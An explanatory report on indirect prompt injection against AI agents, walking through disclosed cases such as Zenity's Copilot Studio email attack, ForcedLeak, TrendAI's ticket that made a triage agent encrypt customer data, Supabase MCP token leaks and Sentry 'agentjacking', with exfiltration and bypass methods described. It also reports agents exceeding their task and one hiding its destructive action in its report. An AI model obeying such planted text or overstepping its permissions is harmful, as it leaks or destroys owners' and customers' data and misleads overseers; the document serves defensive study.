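# Instructions planted in tickets, dependency READMEs and search results, and what they expose in support, coding and research agents

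## How agents come to read strangers' text, and why they may obey it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works by "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", in the words of Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about the security of such programs since 2022. The tools can include a database query, a web search, a command shell or an email account. Companies use agents to answer customers' tickets, write and repair software, and gather material for reports. This work involves reading text by people the agent's owner does not know. A customer wrote the ticket, an unpaid volunteer may have written a software package's documentation, and anyone may have written a web page.

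If one of these strangers includes instructions for the agent in their text, the agent may carry them out with whatever access its owner has given it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection and the planted text an injected instruction. The attacker only has to write something the agent will later read, and doesn't need a password or a conversation with the agent.

### The agent's loop

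*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents use the same basic loop. An ordinary program called the harness surrounds the model. The harness assembles a prompt from the owner's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and produces more tokens in response. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer.

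A model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which saves computation, so the context grows until the harness condenses it to save room. A passage the agent fetched in its third step is therefore usually still there in its thirtieth, in the same sequence as the owner's instructions.

In an invented example, a garden furniture shop uses an agent to handle its support tickets. The agent can open tickets, look up customer records and send replies. One customer writes that her bench is late. Below the complaint, she asks for the reply to include the address and last order of another customer, whom she names.

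The harness first gives the model the owner's instructions and a notice that a ticket has arrived. The model requests the ticket, and the harness appends its full text, including the complaint and the extra sentence. The model then requests the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, and the harness appends the delivery date. The model may then write a reply about the bench without acting on the extra sentence. Or it may request the second customer's record and put that customer's address in the reply. The database returns this record because the agent's account can read every record, so the address can leak even when every tool works as intended.

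### From direct to indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was given a text to translate that contained a request to write something else. GPT-3 followed that request, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

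In those first examples, the person typing to the model was also the attacker, which makes them direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the user is innocent and the instructions arrive in material that the application retrieves. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 test applications. An attacker can leave the text on a web page for a search to find, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. In Bing Chat's browser sidebar, instructions on a page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them.

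The furniture shop's ticket is a borderline case between direct and indirect injection, since its author will receive the agent's reply. It counts as indirect because the owner sets the task and the agent receives the ticket as material to work on.

Both forms differ from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment only for the model's maker. In the shop's case, the attack harms the shop and its other customer.

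### One stream of tokens

The comparison with SQL injection is useful mainly because it shows why prompt injection may be harder to fix. In SQL injection, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and careless code pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such separation. A model doesn't distinguish instructions from data, since there is "only ever 'next token'", and so the attack may never have a complete fix.

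In 2022, Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate slots, and that instructions planted in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the language model architecture of the time.

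Developers label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's system, each item of the initial prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But the label only indicates how much weight the text should have, and whether the model gives it that weight depends on what the model has learned.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation of why that learning falls short. In conversational training data, labels and style always go together. Text labelled as the user's looks like questions, and text labelled as the model's own reasoning sounds like analysis, so a model can identify the speaker by either cue. To separate the two, the researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained probes to detect the label from the model's internal activity. Since nothing else differed,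 the probes could pick up only the label. They showed that when style and label conflict, the model follows the style. It internally represents text that imitates a trusted role as belonging to that role, and the text gains the role's privileges. Position in the prompt and plain statements about who is speaking can have a similar effect. On this account, the customer's extra sentence would be more likely to work if she wrote it like a note from the shop's manager.

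Model makers train models not to obey instructions planted in outside text, and application developers mark that text as data. David C thinks these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. They can still make an agent considerably less likely to obey, so it may follow a planted instruction but won't always.

Researchers express those odds as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the injected instruction asked. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) gave a coding agent five Python repair tasks and planted instructions in five kinds of place, including the README (the file that introduces a software project), code comments and tool output. They ran each combination of task and place three times, giving 75 runs for each arrangement of permissions. Under the three conventional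 arrangements, the agent carried out the injected action in 33 to 47 of the 75 runs, or 44 to 63%.

Such a rate applies only to the model, harness and planted texts that were tested. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that one small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks replayed from GitHub. Even a low rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who sends a hundred tickets has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a patient attacker will improve the wording between them. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

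### The confused deputy

An attacker who gets an agent to obey gains the use of its permissions. Computer scientists had a name for this situation long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

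Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having both the user's authority and its own, with no way to keep them apart. The shop's agent is in the same position. It can query the database when the customer cannot, and a sentence she writes may be enough to direct the query.

Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a right to a specific file, so that naming a file was no longer enough to write to it. David C doubts that any similar fix will work for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to judge the danger by the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. Designers who do this focus on the agent and the system around it rather than the wording of the planted text.

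### Four questions for every case

We can describe those surroundings by asking who can write the text, whose agent reads it, what permissions that agent has, and through what channel data could leave.

Nakibly and Babo show that attacks on GitHub can reach different agents through READMEs and issues. A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack placed there hits the visitors. Anyone with an account can write an issue, which is a public fault report or request, and the maintainers' own agents read it. Nakibly and Babo also point out that a person and an agent may not see the same text. GitHub's pages do not display certain comments in an issue's raw text, but most agents receive the raw text, so a maintainer who checks the issue by eye can miss the attack completely.

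Agents' permissions vary more than their roles suggest. On GitHub, even triage agents, which sort and label new issues, commonly hold a token, a credential that may let them change the project's code. Agents that run inside automated build and test systems often also have a command shell and access to stored secrets.

Many agents acquire further permissions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions as tools, and a client on the agent's side sends it the model's requests and returns the results. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard and criticizes its security. Authentication is optional, and the protocol's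 own documentation states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. With GitHub's MCP server, for instance, a user could end up giving an agent read and write access to every repository, public and private, when the task concerned only one. The harness may not provide the missing protection. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits what a program can access, applies to the built-in shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

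An agent can send data out through obvious channels such as email, web requests and public comments, but also through images, which are easier to overlook. The agent writes a message containing a link to a picture on the attacker's server, with private data in the link's address, and the data leaves when the reader's software loads the picture. Willison has collected many cases of exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read. In one from January 2026, researchers planted instructions in an email, and the mail assistant Superhuman, asked only to summarize recent mail, submitted the content of dozens of other messages to a Google Form. In another, from May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain external images, so opening one was enough to leak data.

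### The lethal trifecta, and harm without it

Willison's "lethal trifecta" summarizes much of this as a test for the risk of data theft. He warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three because it can open customer records, reads tickets and sends replies. If it could open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the request for somebody else's address would fail even if the model tried to comply. MCP makes it easy to combine all three by accident, since users mix tools from different sources. Willison notes that GitHub's MCP server combined them in a single tool.

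Other kinds of harm don't require a data leak. Suppose the customer had asked the agent to delete the other customer's record, and the agent had a tool for that. No data would leave the shop, but the record would be gone, like the billing file in Hardy's story. Greshake and colleagues found that planted text could also make a search assistant misstate its results or choose its sources selectively. Even an agent that can only read the open web and write a summary is exposed to this, and the damage occurs when somebody relies on the summary.

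Meta took a step towards covering such cases with its "Agents Rule of Two", which lists forced actions and system disruption alongside exfiltration. As reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. The diagram marks every pair as safe. Willison objected, in an addition to his post *New prompt injection papers*, that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without access to anything sensitive. The objection also applies to the false report, where the input alone is enough to mislead a reader. The trifecta is therefore a good test for theft, but passing it does not rule out destruction or deception.

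The table gives typical answers to the four questions for three common kinds of agent. Individual products differ, above all in permissions.

| | Ticketing agent | Coding agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the text? | Any customer, or anyone who can send mail to the support address | Authors of packages, contributors to the project, anyone who can file an issue | Anyone who can publish a page that a search may return |
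| Whose agent reads it? | The company's | The developer's or the project's | The researcher's or the employer's |
| What permissions does it have? | Reading customer records; sometimes refunds, changes or deletions | Reading and changing files, running commands, often using stored credentials | Searching and reading the web; sometimes private files or mail |
| What outbound channel exists? | The reply to the customer, other email | Web requests from the shell, published code, public comments | Web requests, links and images in the finished report |

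## A customer-service agent that answers mail and can query customer records

In 2025 the security company Zenity built an agent much like the furniture shop's and attacked it by email. Zenity copied an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent in a video in October 2024. According to *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs' pair of articles about the attack, McKinsey's agent watches an inbox for client requests. When one arrives, the agent looks up the client's earlier engagements, works out which consultant should handle the matter and emails that consultant the background, all without an employee's involvement.

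### The replica

Zenity's "slimmed-down replica" did the same job for a made-up support desk. An email from anyone to the support inbox started it. Its knowledge source was a file listing the support representative for each account. One of its two main tools fetched records from Salesforce, a system companies use to store customer data, and the other sent email. Zenity instructed the agent to work out which account a request came from and forward the request to that account's representative.

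Zenity used its own agent and data for the demonstration, but ran them on the real Copilot Studio with its built-in protections. The file had about ten rows, and Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that the Salesforce environment was a sandbox, or test environment. Because Zenity did not attack McKinsey's agent, the demonstration is evidence of what Microsoft's platform allowed, but it doesn't show how well McKinsey had protected its own clients.

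### From the first email to the customer records

An attacker doesn't know at first whether a person or an agent reads a support inbox. In PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, researchers test this by finding a support address on the company's website and emailing it an instruction to reply to a different address. If a reply arrives there, an agent is reading the mail and will follow a stranger's instructions. The PromptRiskDB page is a copy of the case's entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

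The researchers then got the agent to describe its set-up. One email asked for the names of its knowledge sources, and the agent mailed them back. Another, worded almost the same way, asked for its tools. The agent listed the Salesforce and email tools, along with an internal Copilot Studio function that agents use to search their knowledge sources. The researchers could then refer to the file and the tools by name.

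In their next email, they asked for the contents of the file and received all of it within seconds. Zenity estimates that the agent could send about 100 rows at a time. In the last email, they told the agent to fetch customer records from Salesforce and mail them back. The reply contained dozens of records, as many as fitted into one message, although Zenity describes the result as the company's entire customer database. A real attacker could presumably have requested more in further emails.

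The attack required no clicks from employees, but it depended on an email tool that could send to any address. The replica's job didn't require that, because it was built to forward requests to the company's own representatives. Restricting the tool to company addresses would have blocked this way of getting data out.

Many support agents have to answer customers, so their replies are a way for data to leave the company. A company can block external images and web requests, but it can't stop the agent from writing to strangers without ending the service.

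### Microsoft's fix

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the company had mainly added a classifier, a program that screens incoming text for injected instructions before the agent receives it. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity Labs expects differently worded ones to succeed, because an attacker can vary the phrasing, tone and language indefinitely.

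Zenity has a commercial reason to doubt Microsoft's protection, since it sells its own for Copilot Studio agents. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary, reaches a similar view. Although it describes many security researchers' reports as overhyped, it takes this one seriously because Microsoft did, and it accepts that the fix works only for the attack as described.

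A later case supports that judgement. Capsule Security, another vendor, found that text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could make a connected Copilot Studio agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported it on 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's first fix, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. In Capsule's tests, the agent sent data out even when safety mechanisms had flagged the request, according to CSO Online (2026).

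Zenity's own accounts differ on whether the technology or the builder was to blame. *AgentFlayer* warns that agents aren't safe by design even when their owners build them correctly, but a Zenity product page calls the demonstration agent "misconfigured". Both accounts are partly right, because the builder chose to let any email start the agent, and Copilot Studio then let the text of that email redirect the agent's tools.

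Zenity advises listing the exact addresses that may start an agent. This could work for a firm with a fixed set of clients, although one of those clients could still be the attacker. It doesn't suit an ordinary support desk, which has to accept mail from people it has never dealt with.

### ForcedLeak: a public form and an employee's question

In the second case, the stranger's text arrived through a web form and was stored until an employee dealt with it. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a public form on a website and stores each submission as a "lead", or possible customer. On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported an attack that combined the two, which it called ForcedLeak. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives its severity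 as 9.4.

Noma published its account on 25 September, and *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts it in full. Noma first asked Agentforce a general-knowledge question about mixing colours. The agent answered, which the researchers took as a sign that it would accept requests unrelated to Salesforce data. They then looked for a field in the form that could hold a long list of instructions. The name, company and email fields allowed 40 or 80 characters each, but the description field allowed 42,000.

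The form stored the text as part of an ordinary lead. Nothing happened until an employee asked Agentforce to check that lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results, which is a normal request in a sales department. Agentforce read the description, treated the instructions in it as part of the task and looked up the email addresses of the company's other leads.

The addresses leaked through the URL of an image, a channel that Willison has documented in many other products. To prevent this, Salesforce let its pages load images only from a list of trusted domains. But the registration of one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The employee's browser therefore allowed the image's URL and sent the data to Noma's server.

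Willison called ForcedLeak a "classic lethal trifecta" bug in a September 2025 post. An employee was present this time, but that provided little protection because she had no reason to suspect her request, and the data left when the answer appeared on her screen. An attacker wouldn't need to know when she would ask, since the lead could sit in the database for weeks.

Salesforce recovered the expired domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*). Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that the patches prevent agents' output from going to untrusted addresses (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*). This closes the channel Noma used however the planted text is worded, which a classifier can't guarantee, but it doesn't stop the agent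 from obeying the text.

In April 2026, Capsule again planted instructions in a public lead form, and Agentforce returned the lead data by email, Security Boulevard reports. A list of trusted web addresses does not help when the agent has permission to send mail. Salesforce called the problem "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online, but also made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, Claw Times reports. This reduces the risk, but a company that wants its support desk to run unattended has a reason to switch the default off.

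### A ticket that reaches the database

Zenity and Noma demonstrated theft. Trend Micro, which publishes this research as TrendAI, also showed how an attacker could use a support ticket to destroy data. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, from the company's 2026 series, introduces the term "return-to-tool" for an injected instruction that makes an agent use its authorized tools against the party it serves. The attacker needs no malware or stolen password. Every action comes from the agent's own account, so the logs show an approved agent making approved calls.

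In the first experiment described in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, a triage agent read tickets from a PostgreSQL database and replied in comments that customers could see. The same database contained a table of access tokens and keys for other systems. The agent reached the database through an MCP server whose makers described it as read-only, so in principle it could read all the data but not change it.

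The server enforced this by running each query in a read-only transaction, a block of operations during which the database refuses changes. But it passed the query to PostgreSQL as a single string, and PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one string. A query could therefore end the read-only transaction and then make changes in a new one. TrendAI's ticket, written to resemble an internal procedure, contained instructions for the agent to do this. The agent used two tool calls to read the tokens and write them into the comments on the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them like any other reply.

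Datadog had already disclosed the flaw in August 2025, a month after the server was retired, but a packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads remained available on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software. TrendAI reported the copy in January 2026 and Docker removed it. TrendAI argues that the flaw was harmless in practice until someone connected an agent to the server, because no employee would type such a query by accident. This is plausible for a tool that only employees use. The write-up leaves unclear how the agent posted its ordinary replies to the database if its connection was read-only.

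The second experiment didn't need a flaw in the database software. A timer started the triage agent at regular intervals, and its only task was to read the latest ticket and give it a priority. Its database account could also change other tables. TrendAI submitted a ticket through the public form with instructions to encrypt the customers' email addresses. The agent enabled PostgreSQL's own encryption functions and replaced every address in the customer table with unreadable text that only the attacker's passphrase could restore. It then set the ticket's priority and reported only the priority change.

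Customers of such a company could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords, even if no data left its systems. The company might recover the passphrase from the database's internal log, but a self-hosted PostgreSQL system doesn't archive that log by default and may overwrite it within minutes or hours.

TrendAI went through seven versions of the ticket, using ChatGPT to improve them, before one worked reliably. It reproduced the result with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, but gives no success rate for any of them. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse this wording. The agent didn't mention the encryption partly because the researchers had told it not to explain its database operations. An operator who saw every query would have had a better chance of noticing the encryption.

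### Why a list of approved tools is not enough

Limiting an agent to a short list of approved tools is not enough to prevent these attacks. Every agent in this section already had such a list. Zenity's agent needed to fetch records and send email, and its list allowed both without specifying whose records it could fetch or who could receive them. The model made those choices each time, after reading the attacker's email.

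Database permissions are a finer control, and TrendAI's experiments show less about their limits than it claims. In both experiments, the agent's permissions were much wider than its job required. *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, from TrendAI, argues that standard role-based access control, which gives each account rights to particular tables and operations, is insufficient because the encrypting agent was authorized to change the email column. But an agent that only sets priorities doesn't need to change customers' addresses, and the account TrendAI itself recommends, which can update only the priority column, would have stopped the attack. TrendAI also concedes that a triage agent has no legitimate reason to read the table of tokens.

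TrendAI's third experiment is better evidence for its argument, although it involved identity checks at a bank instead of a support desk. An agent copied details from customers' passport images into a database table and showed each customer the result for confirmation. Hidden text in one passport led it to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, and the confirmation page then displayed them. Table-level permissions can't prevent this, because the agent has to read and write the table to do its job. The database has to restrict the agent to the current customer's row, whatever query the model sends.

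TrendAI tested 200 planted texts of this kind on each of 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. A model needed to leak only once in 200 attempts to count, so the result shows that the weakness was widespread but not how often an attack would succeed.

Even a single-purpose tool can do damage through the values it accepts. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent with a few narrow functions in Copilot Studio and attacked it by typing to it directly (direct injection). The agent disclosed other customers' card details and used its permitted booking-update function to change a price from $1,000 to $0.

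The furniture shop could restrict its agent to the record of the customer who wrote the ticket. A consulting firm's agent that compares a request with earlier work for several clients is harder to restrict this way because it may need many records.

### Whether anyone was harmed

None of the three companies reports a real victim. Mitchell notes that Zenity's attack exposed no real Salesforce records, and PromptRiskDB classes the attack as an exercise. Noma sent data to its own server to prove the flaw to Salesforce, and TrendAI attacked systems it had built for the purpose.

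All three sell security products, and so does Capsule. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent-security platform. Microsoft, Salesforce and Docker each acted on a report, which is good evidence that the flaws existed. The vendors' commercial interests are a better reason to doubt claims about how many companies are exposed. Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar attacks, for example, but Mitchell, who reports the number, doesn't explain how Zenity arrived at it. The number also doesn't measure how much data is at risk, since a public agent that can read only a page of opening hours has little to leak.

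The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that no attack has happened. The company's own agent would send the stolen record in an ordinary email, and Office 365 for IT Pros describes the relevant log entry as very hard to find. Noma advised Salesforce's customers to search their stored leads for suspicious instructions, since planted text could have been there for some time.

The thefts of customer records that Mitchell describes from the summer of 2025 used older methods than planted instructions. At Workday, criminals called or wrote, posing as the company's own HR or IT staff, to obtain information from its customer database. At Google, they persuaded administrators to install a counterfeit version of a Salesforce data tool.

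## Support tickets and error reports opened by a staff member's assistant

In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce, the planted text did nothing until an employee asked the agent about it. Three demonstrations against software developers, from mid-2025 to July 2026, worked similarly. In each, a developer asked an assistant to deal with an item in a queue, and the assistant acted with the developer's access. Unlike the account of an unattended support agent, which is set up for one job, a developer's access covers everything she works on, so it is nearly always wider than a single ticket requires.

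### A ticket in a Supabase database

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases to web and mobile app developers. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis set up a Supabase database with row-level security switched on. It used Supabase's MCP server to connect the database to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

Row-level security adds a condition to an account's table permissions that the database checks for each row. The furniture shop could, for instance, make a ticket visible only if its customer number matches that of the logged-in customer. A customer who asks for all tickets then gets only her own, however she words the query. TrendAI's passport-reading agent needed this kind of limit.

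Some accounts must be exempt from row-level rules so that someone can repair data or run reports across all customers. Cursor was using one of these accounts, which Supabase calls service_role. General Analysis, quoted in Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), explains that the assistant bypassed every row-level rule while also reading messages from customers.

The attacker in this scenario files a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the assistant by name, telling it to read a table of tokens for other services and write the contents back into the ticket. Later, a developer asks the assistant, Cursor, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor fetches them, reads the instructions, queries the token table and writes the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

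TrendAI's later PostgreSQL experiment moved tokens by the same route, but its agent could write only because of a flaw in the MCP server. In General Analysis's demonstration, Cursor's account had write access by design. Willison noted that a single MCP server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so a developer could be exposed without connecting anything else.

### Supabase's reply

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, published on 16 September 2025, accepts that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. But the company said it knew of no reported case in which a customer had lost data through MCP, and it denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said remains "fully enforced". It then acknowledged that the MCP server may operate with higher privileges and had done so here. The denial is technically correct, because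 the database enforced its rules on every account they applied to, but they didn't apply to the assistant's account and so didn't protect customers' data from it.

Supabase had already tried to make the model less likely to obey instructions planted in the data. It wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers. The company concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

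Supabase also offered a read-only mode. This would have stopped Cursor from writing the tokens into the ticket, but Cursor could still have read them and might have had another tool for sending them out. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in this mode.

Its central advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live database that customers use. Developers should give the agent a test database or an anonymized copy instead. A copy of the ticket table would still contain the attacker's passage, but the agent would find no real tokens, and the attacker couldn't see a reply written to the copy.

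This advice doesn't fit the developer's request very well, because she wanted the latest tickets, which are in the live database. Supabase acknowledges that many of its users build apps alone by prompting an AI and have no separate test database, so the most exposed users are probably the least likely to follow the advice. For them, Supabase was planning access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a "production mode" that would lock down riskier functions.

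### An error report that anyone can file

Strangers can write to an error log as well as to a support desk, though developers are less likely to expect it. Sentry, a widely used service, collects reports of software failures. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report. The visitor has no Sentry account, so the page includes a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which anyone can find in the page's source code. The key lets its holder file reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. As long as only people read the reports, a stranger with the key could probably do little worse than fill the log with false ones.

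Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack on coding agents that Tenet named "agentjacking". The attacker copies a site's Sentry DSN and uses it to submit a fake error report. The report's "Resolution" section is formatted like Sentry's own repair advice and contains a command that runs the attacker's package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. When a developer later asks her agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the section as guidance and runs the command on her machine.

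The package then runs with the developer's privileges. It can collect her cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials and send them to the attacker's server. The agent doesn't need an email tool or other outbound channel, because the package can make the connection itself. The disguise fits the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models give text the privileges of the role it imitates. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

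### What Tenet's numbers measure

Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations. Propelex's *Every step was authorized the MCP trust flaw behind agentjacking* describes them as organisations with DSNs open to injection, and gives a figure of 71 for sites in a ranking of the top million. The larger figure is therefore the number of organisations where a stranger could file a false report, whether or not they had an agent that would read it.

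In its summary, Tenet Security also reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing", at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's Barak Sternberg, gives the figure as more than 100 organisations, one of them worth roughly $250 billion. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet therefore seems to have tested well outside its own laboratory.

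It is unclear whether these organisations had agreed to the test. Tenet's summary doesn't mention consent. Propelex calls them "consenting", but Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* calls them real-world targets, and Tenet writes about the scale at which agents can be hijacked "in the wild". If the organisations had not agreed, Tenet ran code on other companies' computers without permission. Consent would also affect how to interpret the count, because a company that has agreed to a test may ask its agent to look at the errors that day, while a real attacker has to wait until somebody does.

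The most widely repeated figure is the 85% success rate that Infosecurity Magazine reports across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web attributes it to controlled tests but doesn't give the number of attempts or explain whether a report that no agent opened counted as a failure. If Tenet had sent a report to all 2,388 organisations, 100 successes would be a success rate of about 4%. If the 100 successes and the 85% come from the same trials, there were about 118 attempts. The 85% is probably how often an agent ran the command after reading the report, rather than the chance that a false report sent to an exposed company would succeed.

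Tenet's business is securing AI agents, and it benefits from the conclusion that only protection at the agent's runtime can catch the attack. Tenet is right that firewalls and access controls would miss it, because the developer had authorized the agent and the agent had authorized access to Sentry. But a prompt asking the developer to approve each command would at least show her the name of the package. She might still approve the command, because it would appear to be Sentry's advice.

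### Sentry's response and the August follow-up

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's attack, an even narrower defence than the classifier Microsoft added after Zenity's report.

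Sentry has a good reason not to restrict who can file reports. The service relies on reports from visitors' browsers, and a password would shut them out. Sentry has more control over how its MCP server presents the reports, and could label the parts that strangers may have written. But if agents ignored a direct instruction not to trust such data, labels might not help much either.

In its next demonstration, at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Tenet presented attacks through three services under the name "Ghostjacking". One of them used Seer, Sentry's own AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Seer read the false report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then trusted the fix and ran it. This exposed another weakness in labelling, because a label on the original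 report would be of little use when the coding agent receives the advice from Seer.

Another attack used Cloudflare's firewall, which protects websites by blocking suspicious requests. The firewall copies each blocked request word for word into a log, so instructions planted in a request can still reach an agent when an analyst asks it to review the log. The agent may treat the planted request as a genuine finding and change the company's DNS records, which determine where its web traffic and email go. Tenet reported that the technique worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code with the set-up Cloudflare recommends.

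The third service was Datadog, which monitors software and servers. Tenet found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys that a stranger could use to plant a false alert. The accompanying claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable appears to rest on the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). Like the count of 2,388 Sentry users, these figures don't measure how many have an agent that reads the logs and can act on them.

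### A hidden comment in a code review

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, running automated builds and tracking work. To change a project's code, a developer opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a written description, and a colleague reviews it. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold reported that text in the description could take over the reviewer's agent. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes the attack and includes the news site's own check of the code.

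A pull request's description, like a GitHub issue, can contain HTML comments, which the agent receives but the web page doesn't display. In Manifold's test, a contributor to one project hid instructions in such a comment, and a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request. The agent started an automated build in another project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted it as a comment on the pull request. This let the contributor read a page they didn't have permission to open.

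Manifold got this result with both Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot CLI. It let the agents use every tool without asking for approval, so the reviewer had no chance to notice an odd request. Many developers might refuse if an agent asked to start a build in an unrelated project. Manifold expects more teams to start reviews automatically, with nobody reading each result.

Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting into the server. It puts markers around outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied spotlighting to wiki pages and build logs, but not in the function that returns pull requests, whose text any contributor can write. The markers might not have stopped Manifold's attack, but their omission shows that programmers can miss a function when they have to add a defence to each one separately.

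The Hacker News found the gap still in the code on 21 July, and no release had fixed it. Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not say whether it would change the code. It pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to run an AI tool on the text. These conditions limit the attack, but an ordinary code review can meet both.

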